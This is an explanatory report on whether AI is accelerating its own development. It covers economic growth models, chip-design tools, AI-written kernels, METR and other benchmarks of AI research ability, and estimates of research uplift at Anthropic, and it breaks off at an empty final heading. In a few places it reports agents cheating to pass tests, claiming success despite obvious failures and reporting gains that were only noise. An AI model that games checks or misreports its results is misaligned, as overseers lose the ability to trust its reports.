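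The same equation can describe a whole economy, with GDP in place of a developer's budget. By this measure, the loop hardly exists yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Respondents expected it, on average, to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If models gained 42 index points over those three years, output would rise by about 0.02 per cent per point, compared with the 15 per cent required for the training-compute term. The revenue loop therefore works today mainly because AI is taking a growing share of spending. That cannot continue indefinitely unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster.

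### When the whole economy joins in

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, so better algorithms can help chip designers, and better chips can help people who write algorithms. Higher output also pays for more research and more compute. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

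The condition depends on how much of the economy's income goes to labour, how fast returns to research diminish in each sector, and what share of tasks AI can do. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists report that AI could meet the condition by doing only 13 per cent of tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

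The 13 per cent threshold depends on the model's assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, which means that tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter and that physical constraints may slow the construction of compute, but they argue that the economy can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They also say that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the explosive stage.

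The six-year result leaves out the bottlenecks, and six years is only enough time for one or two generations of new chip factories. The result is best read as an illustration of how strongly the loops can reinforce one another, not as a forecast. The paper also isn't independent support for the condition in Cunningham and colleagues, because their paper builds on it and Basil Halperin is an author of both.

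### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

AI could affect hardware soonest through chip design, where the best-known attempt is Google's AlphaChip. AlphaChip does macro placement, the step of deciding where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. It divides the chip into a grid and places the blocks one at a time, and a second program arranges clusters of small components around them. The training program then scores the layout on wiring length, density and congestion, and adjusts the system to make good layouts more likely. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that the method produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in less than six hours.

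A 2022 study inside Google and a later one by outside academics both concluded that a well-built version of an older method, simulated annealing, beat Google's method. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve it and occasionally accepts a worse one, which helps it avoid getting stuck. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Google's reply to the outside study, objected that the study had not been peer-reviewed. It also objected that the academics had skipped pre-training, used too little compute and tested outdated chip technologies, and might have stopped some runs too early.

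The academics then repeated their work to meet these objections. In a revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024. They doubled the length of training to 400 rounds, used about ten times as many processes to gather training data, and added designs for modern 7-nanometre chips. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better, with far less computing.

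This is strong evidence that AlphaChip was not the best method on designs that outsiders can test. It is weaker evidence about Google's own TPUs, because Google had not released all the data and code by November 2025. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues consider that a flaw in the original paper, since a claim nobody can reproduce deserves less trust.

Even a clear success would have been weak evidence for self-improvement. Macro placement is one of many steps in designing a chip, and AlphaChip is a specialised system, so a better language model would not automatically improve it.

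### AlphaEvolve's savings

AlphaEvolve comes closer to a real self-improvement loop because Google's language model, Gemini, proposes the changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes.

Google used it to improve the rule that assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory may have idle processors that no job can use. The new rule compares what a job needs with what each machine has free, so fewer resources are left unusable. This produced the 0.7 per cent saving mentioned earlier. The total computing power of the world's AI chips grows by 0.7 per cent in less than three days.

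The 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time came from a faster kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up this kernel, which multiplies matrices, by 23 per cent. The kernel had therefore taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, because AlphaEvolve's search took days instead of several months.

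The results for chip design are harder to measure. In 2025 AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, although the ordinary design software had found the same improvement independently. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in TPU design. The system had proposed a circuit so unusual and efficient that engineers built it into the next generation of chips. It had also found better rules for what a chip keeps in its fast memory in two days, work that had previously taken people months.

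These changes are good evidence that a language model can contribute to the chips its successors will run on. But a single circuit is a small part of a chip, and Google has not published how much faster or more efficient the changes make a whole TPU. The announcement also comes from Google, which sells access to AlphaEvolve.

In another result from the 2026 announcement, the semiconductor company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, several times faster. Its engineers can now run much larger simulations, but the company still has to turn better simulations into working machines.

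### Chip code written by AI

The strongest results in hardware-related work have come from writing kernels, because a computer can check within minutes whether the code is correct and how fast it runs. When researchers released a test called KernelBench in February 2025, the best model solved only 4 per cent of its hardest tasks, according to Import AI (2026). By the start of 2026, Meta was using an AI system to write kernels continuously for hundreds of models that serve its users.

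Progress continued during the year. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's Fable model wrote the fastest entry on a harder version of the test, running 18.7 times as fast as the baseline. The entry was a megakernel, which combines many operations into one program so that the chip spends less time moving data between them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the benchmark's leaderboard is public, so readers can check the ranking. Cursor had a group of agents work without human help for three weeks on 235 kernel problems for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and reports an average speedup of 38 per cent. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents that used about 1.9 billion tokens also beat standard code by a wide margin on Blackwell chips, and no one on the team wrote or tuned any of the kernels by hand.

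A test based on real workloads gave a much less favourable result. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six frontier coding agents on 440 tasks drawn from about 20 models in commercial use. The best agent's kernels reached only 10.7 per cent of the estimated hardware limit, and no agent matched the code engineers had already deployed.

These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. If a simple program runs at 2 per cent of a chip's limit, a version that is 18.7 times as fast reaches 37 per cent, and an expert may already have written a faster one. The commercial workloads also ran on different chips, such as NVIDIA's H20, which have plenty of memory but limited arithmetic capacity. Agents may be worse at writing code for these than for Blackwell. For a developer that has already tuned its most important kernels, the 10.7 per cent figure is more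 relevant. Agents can save more on the many less important kernels that nobody has had time to improve.

### Savings that run out and gains that compound

These efficiency gains all act like extra chips, but most are limited. Kernels that already run at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. If developers used that gain for training, it would add about 4.5 points to the capabilities index, or roughly four months of progress at the recent pace. A better scheduler has a similar limit because it can recover only idle resources.

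New chips restore some of the room for improvement, because engineers have to rewrite and retune kernels for each generation. If agents do this in weeks instead of months, developers get the full benefit of each new chip sooner. This advantage recurs with each generation but does not grow. A developer that always reaches full speed three months earlier stays three months ahead of where it would have been, but its rate of progress does not change.

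For gains to compound, each improvement has to build on the last and make the next one easier to find. Chip technology has a better record of this than scheduling or kernels, since computing has been getting cheaper for about 60 years. That is why hardware research counts for so much in the calculations by Davidson and colleagues. But AI would have to contribute to the underlying technology, such as transistors, memory and lithography, and it is unclear whether it can, because the public results so far concern circuits and software.

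### Robots that build chip factories

Tom Davidson and other researchers at Forethought argue that AI and robots could eventually expand chip production themselves. AI systems would plan new factories and manage their suppliers, while robots would put up the buildings and install the machines. The factories would produce chips to run more AI systems and control more robots, which would build more factories. This chip-production loop would not need better chips. Copying an existing factory requires no new ideas, so the loop could continue even if research had run into strongly diminishing returns.

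Economic theory supports the general logic. In most economies, extra machines become less useful when there are too few people to operate them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically increase growth, even if people still did all the research, because machines could then replicate themselves.

The loop's speed would depend on how long a set of machines takes to copy itself. If each generation of factories took three to five years to build and doubled total capacity, production would grow by only 15 to 26 per cent a year. To match the present 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales without better chips, each generation would need 16 times the capacity of the one before if it took three years to build, and almost 100 times if it took five. Robots would therefore have to build much faster than people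 do now, or in far greater numbers.

The argument lacks physical evidence that robots could build chip factories. The calculations by Davidson and colleagues use labour's share of income and past returns to research, which don't show how much of a chip factory robots could build or how soon they could build their own replacements. The robots would also have to expand the supply of lithography machines, pure chemicals and other inputs, because the slowest supplier limits the whole loop. A useful first demonstration, which nobody has yet achieved, would be a factory for one type of chipmaking machine, built and run almost entirely by robots.

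### How quickly each loop could turn

The table gives approximate times for one cycle of each loop, using the construction and manufacturing times described earlier.

| Loop | Time for one cycle | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | days for a small improvement, three months or more for a large training run | experiments and training |
| Revenue | about half a year for new chips, about two years for a one-gigawatt site | sales, manufacturing and construction |
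| Chip design | about a year after engineers finish the design | design, manufacturing and installation |
| Chip production | nearly two years at an existing site, three to five for a new factory | construction and chipmaking machines |

Renting existing chips is quicker, but it mostly moves compute from one user to another. AI-written kernels and schedulers can also take effect within days, so in practice they belong with the software loop, although their potential gains are smaller than those from better algorithms. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the loops beyond algorithms may take five to 20 years to transform society, compared with a few months for the algorithmic one. A timeline near five years would require companies to build factories faster than they do today, or existing factories to supply most of the growth.

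The slower loops also depend more on people outside the developer. A company can use a better algorithm internally the day it finds one, but it has to release its models to earn more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even minor obstacles to release would slow the growth of both revenue and compute. Residents and officials can also block construction. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American datacentre projects in the first three months of 2026.

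A developer could complete 12 to 20 three-month training runs in succession in the time it takes to build one new factory. If the software loop can sustain itself, it will probably be mostly over before AI-built factories add any chips. If it cannot, the speed of AI progress will depend much more on the slower loops.

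## Tests of AI systems on AI research

The strength of the software loop today depends on which parts of AI research AI systems can already do. Research involves choosing a question, designing experiments, writing and running the code, and interpreting the results. In controlled tests, people and AI systems attempt the same tasks under known limits, so the results are easier to interpret than the opinions of a developer's staff. As of late 2026, the best models match or beat skilled people at writing code, and at designing experiments for small, well-defined problems. They seem weaker at choosing what to study, although tests of this are less reliable.

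### Writing and running code

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the geometric average of the successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

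Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours completes 80 per cent of tasks that take people about seven hours, and a third of those that take 54 hours.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, though people often mistake it for how long the agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A task's difficulty also depends on more than how long it takes people. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

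The first four rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
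| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because models were nearing the limit of what the test could measure. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR regards any result above 16 hours on this test as unreliable.

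METR therefore added new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

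The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its test in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same.

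Making tasks ten times longer also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than progress from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. Some of the early growth was less impressive than it looks, but the recent growth began at about an hour, where longer tasks do get steadily harder.

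A passing score doesn't guarantee useful code. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Some agents also pass by cheating. METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated.

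Agents can do much longer jobs when the specification is precise. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) described some coding tasks that would take people weeks but that AI could already complete in April. Agents are also good at running other people's research code. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark 15 months later.

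### Designing experiments and interpreting the results

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn built *TasteVal* to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it codes. The model under test decides what to try and what to conclude, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight open-ended tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use one H100 GPU for 40 hours of computation and last up to 120 hours.

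Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same budgets and coding agent, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of computation to reach a result and a model needed 20, the model's score would be 2.

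The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It is therefore very likely better than the experts on tasks like these, but how much better is uncertain. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, including chips, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Scores have doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final result relative to the experts' results, ignoring how soon the model got there, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have mostly become better at reaching a good result quickly, which saves computing power in experiments but may not lead to better methods.

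The models also invented very little. Another AI model compared 540 of the final submissions with the published literature and found no entirely new component. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the result doesn't show that the models are less inventive than people. Forty hours on one chip may be too short for this kind of invention.

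Claude Fable 5.1 is more clearly weak at interpreting results. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random starting values, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, and seldom stopped testing an unpromising idea partway through.

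One part of the study bears on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model got 1.38 times as much from its experimental compute, but the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The interval around the 1.38 estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning may have had no effect.

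Models could also reduce the number of experiments needed by predicting their results. When asked to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best models closed half the gap between guessing that the score would stay the same and making the best prediction that random variation allows. If they kept improving at the past rate, they would close 90 per cent of the gap by about October 2030.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their results to the condition that Cunningham and colleagues set for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the software loop would probably sustain itself. If people still received a third of the money, the loop would not sustain itself if experiments took more than about 30 per cent of it. OpenAI's experiments probably take more than that, since compute makes up most of its research budget. The calculation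 assumes that models' judgement improves as quickly on frontier research as on problems that fit on one chip.

### Improving a training program that experts have already improved

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes. People have already found most of the easy improvements, so the problem is a harder test than a new one would be.

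In July, METR (2026) used the contest to compare how much progress people and agents make for the same money. It interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model estimate the work behind every record since 2024. METR concluded that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. This cost stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, although economists expect ideas to become harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. One of the contestants said that ideas, not compute, had been the bottleneck.

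METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the programs again. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. At the rate METR estimated for humans, spending $10,000 would have produced an improvement of about 4 per cent.

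METR summarises these results with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same progress. The agent would make more progress than the person only on budgets below the horizon. The table shows how much the horizon depends on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
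| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison disadvantaged the agents because it included the cost of their chips but left out the cost of the chips used by humans. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most agent runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 GPUs. On the other hand, the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest worked only because the agents had tuned the program closely to the contest's target. The maintainer thought the agents had mostly been "fiddling with knobs", but liked GPT-5.5's new way of loading the training data best.

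These models are no longer the best. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The small gains in the July study therefore probably understate what agents can do now. However, beating one skilled person is easier than beating a record that specialists have worked on for two years.

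### Choosing a question or the next step

It is hard to test how well a model chooses research questions, because a question's value may take years to appear. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark therefore measures how often a model agrees with experienced researchers. For each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, the model has to pick the one that the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48 per cent at its lowest, which is no better than guessing. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time.

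This suggests that models have worse judgement than researchers, but the researchers' choices are not a very reliable standard. At first, they matched those of their colleagues only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose after the researchers discussed their scores and Anthropic kept only those they were confident about. A model that disagrees with the researchers might sometimes be right, but the benchmark can't show this because nobody carried out the research.

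In a more practical test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

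Anthropic's test of research decisions seems to give a more favourable result. In 64 per cent of cases in the April 2026 test, a Claude model acting as judge preferred the next step proposed by Claude Mythos Preview to the one a human researcher had taken. According to the essay *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic drew the cases from real sessions in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and picked moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview saw only what had happened before that point, but the judge knew how the session had ended.

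Choosing cases in this way strongly favours the model. Suppose a researcher makes a bad decision one time in ten, and a model does so equally often, but its mistakes are unrelated to the researcher's. In a test that includes only the researcher's mistakes, the model would choose well 90 per cent of the time. In reality, both are likely to go wrong on the same difficult decisions, so an equally good model would score below 90 per cent. But even a model with worse judgement than the researcher could score 64 per cent.

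The judge could also only guess where the model's suggestion would have led, since nobody had tried it. The judge may have preferred the model's reasoning because both are Claude models. The result is still useful evidence that a model can offer a good second opinion when a project is going wrong. To show that the model has better judgement than the researchers overall, Anthropic would have to include decisions the researchers got right.

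### Complete research projects

An AI system can be good at each step and still fail at a whole project, because an early mistake spoils the later work. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had six AI agents attempt four machine learning projects, from idea to finished paper. Three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author.

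The agents lost track of earlier work during long tasks, fell back on familiar methods from their training data, and abandoned the plan when the code was difficult. They also designed weak experiments, lacked specialist knowledge, and claimed success despite obvious failures.

Some of these findings are out of date. Newer models have longer time horizons, which suggests that they lose track less often. In *TasteVal*, 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after 30 hours of computation, compared with only 21 per cent of GPT-5's. Opus 5.5's lead over the experts also indicates that the best current models are not weak at experimental design, at least on small problems.

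Agents' tendency to announce success too early has lasted longer. In the NanoGPT study, METR had to prompt agents to continue because they often stopped before trying very hard, and the weaker agents reported gains that were only noise. Fable 5.1's failure to repeat its experiments is a milder form of the same problem. Agents probably still rely on familiar methods too, since even the best submissions to *TasteVal* mostly recombined published work.

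Complex debugging used to be another common failure. METR cites it as a typical task that takes several hours, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A model with a horizon of one hour, the best available in early 2025, would usually have failed at it. Models with a horizon of 27 hours should usually succeed at debugging that takes a person an afternoon, if a test can confirm that the program works. They would still fail about half the time on problems that take a person more than three working days.

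### What tests with checkable answers leave out

Most of these tests give the model a clear score to improve, and developers can most easily train models on this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on work whose results are harder to check.

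Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in four *TasteVal* tasks by hiding the scoring method and the data that models normally use to check their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, while the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts, unlike the models, had a score to work with. If the falls are real, models get about half as much from their experiments when they have to work out for themselves what counts as progress. But both models lost a similar proportion, so models may be improving just as quickly at this kind of work, from a lower starting point.

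The tests are also smaller in scale than frontier research. Scoring a *TasteVal* submission typically takes less than ten minutes, and a NanoGPT run takes less than two, whereas the merits of a new pretraining method may appear only in a very large training run. The results therefore probably apply best to frontier work that takes little time and computing power to check.

Real projects also involve colleagues, unwritten knowledge and changing goals. The people METR timed for comparison were usually new to the problem, so a developer's own staff would need less time for similar work on code they know. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original test, which are easier to do and to check.

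## How much AI has sped up research inside the developers

Controlled tests measure what AI systems can do on tasks chosen by an evaluator. They don't measure how much faster a developer improves its models, because code that an agent writes in an hour may wait days for chips, or may test an idea that fails. Most of the public evidence on this speedup comes from Anthropic. The strongest is an assessment by METR, which concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic has kept much of the evidence for that conclusion secret. The weakest public evidence is counts of code and staff impressions.

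### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much new code per day into the company's shared programs as in 2021 to 2024. The multiple had been 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for research as a whole. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and the rest on thinking, reading, writing and meetings, and that AI helps only with the code. The simplest economic formula then gives

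uplift = M^β

where M is the multiple of code output and β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, a researcher's total output has risen 2.83-fold.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between code and other work. Kwa found that other values hardly change the answer.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed to explain eightfold output | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
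|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time from coding to the rest of their research as coding gets easier, so only an enormous speedup could explain the eightfold rise in output. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speedup could explain it. Kwa dismisses the first row because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5 per cent of their time coding.

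The answer depends much more on β, the share of researchers' time that coding had taken. Kwa set it at a half because people he asked found that reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9-fold if the share were 30 per cent and 4.3-fold if it were 70 per cent.

Kwa's basic estimate also assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, useful output has risen only 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI helping most with unimportant code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have written by hand, such as one that charts how the tasks in a project depend on one another. On the other hand, if AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the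 basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

Kwa's central estimate is that AI has sped up researchers about 2.5-fold, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The estimate doesn't measure the pace of research, which also depends on compute.

### What staff say, and why they may be wrong

The fourfold uplift in Anthropic's staff survey is higher than Kwa's estimate, but people can interpret it in several ways. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the strongest interpretation, which is that Anthropic would be as happy as it is now if nobody had AI but every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models are that useful.

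In a weaker sense, a fourfold speedup means that people finish the tasks they now choose in a quarter of the time. Many of those tasks may be worth doing only because AI has made them quick. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its own survey, published in May. Respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. They put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027.

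METR is wary of even these lower figures, because people have misjudged AI's help before. In the first half of 2025, it ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. METR (2026) summarises the result as a 20 per cent slowdown, although the developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent. At those rates, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 72 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken about 50.

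If Anthropic's staff overrate AI by the same proportion, their estimated fourfold uplift would actually be about 2.8-fold. But the proportion may well have changed, because the 2025 developers had less experience with AI tools and the tools were much worse.

The slowdown found in METR's first trial is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the trial probably underestimates the speedup. The raw results suggested a speedup of 18 per cent for developers who had been in the first trial and 4 per cent for new ones, with wide margins of error. Developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, although they may just find the work more pleasant with it.

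METR (2026) concluded that the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answers were too coarse, and the framing of the questions may have influenced the replies.

By October 2026, Anthropic staff's estimates had risen much further. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

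### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with staff. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

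*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although Anthropic and other developers give it free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline. It then compared how fast the scores grew before and after October 2025. The table gives the results as reported by Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* and by Bot Mutiny.

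| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range under other methods | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

A rate of 1.9 times the earlier one means that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption can move the estimate almost anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

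METR offers two interpretations of the lower figure, 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 is too low. The published data do not show which is right.

Unreleased models make a lasting change in the pace of progress more believable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could explain the rise as a single jump with the Mythos model, followed by progress at the old pace. The newer internal models lie too high to fit that explanation, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

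The result also depends on the comparison period. Anthropic progressed rather slowly for a while before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster, but the industry as a whole was not slow at the time. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index had already sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, around when METR's comparison period begins. The best models already answer most of the questions in Anthropic's benchmarks, so small errors in the remaining ones can shift the result.

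Most of the METR team concluded from all the evidence, including what it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR is also unsure how far the speedup extends to work without a clear specification.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

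METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, tentatively 80 per cent. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

The interviews suggest how AI might speed up research. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Both may be right, since good tools let new employees try more ideas.

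AI was still mainly helping people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for that view, among other things.

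### What Anthropic redacted

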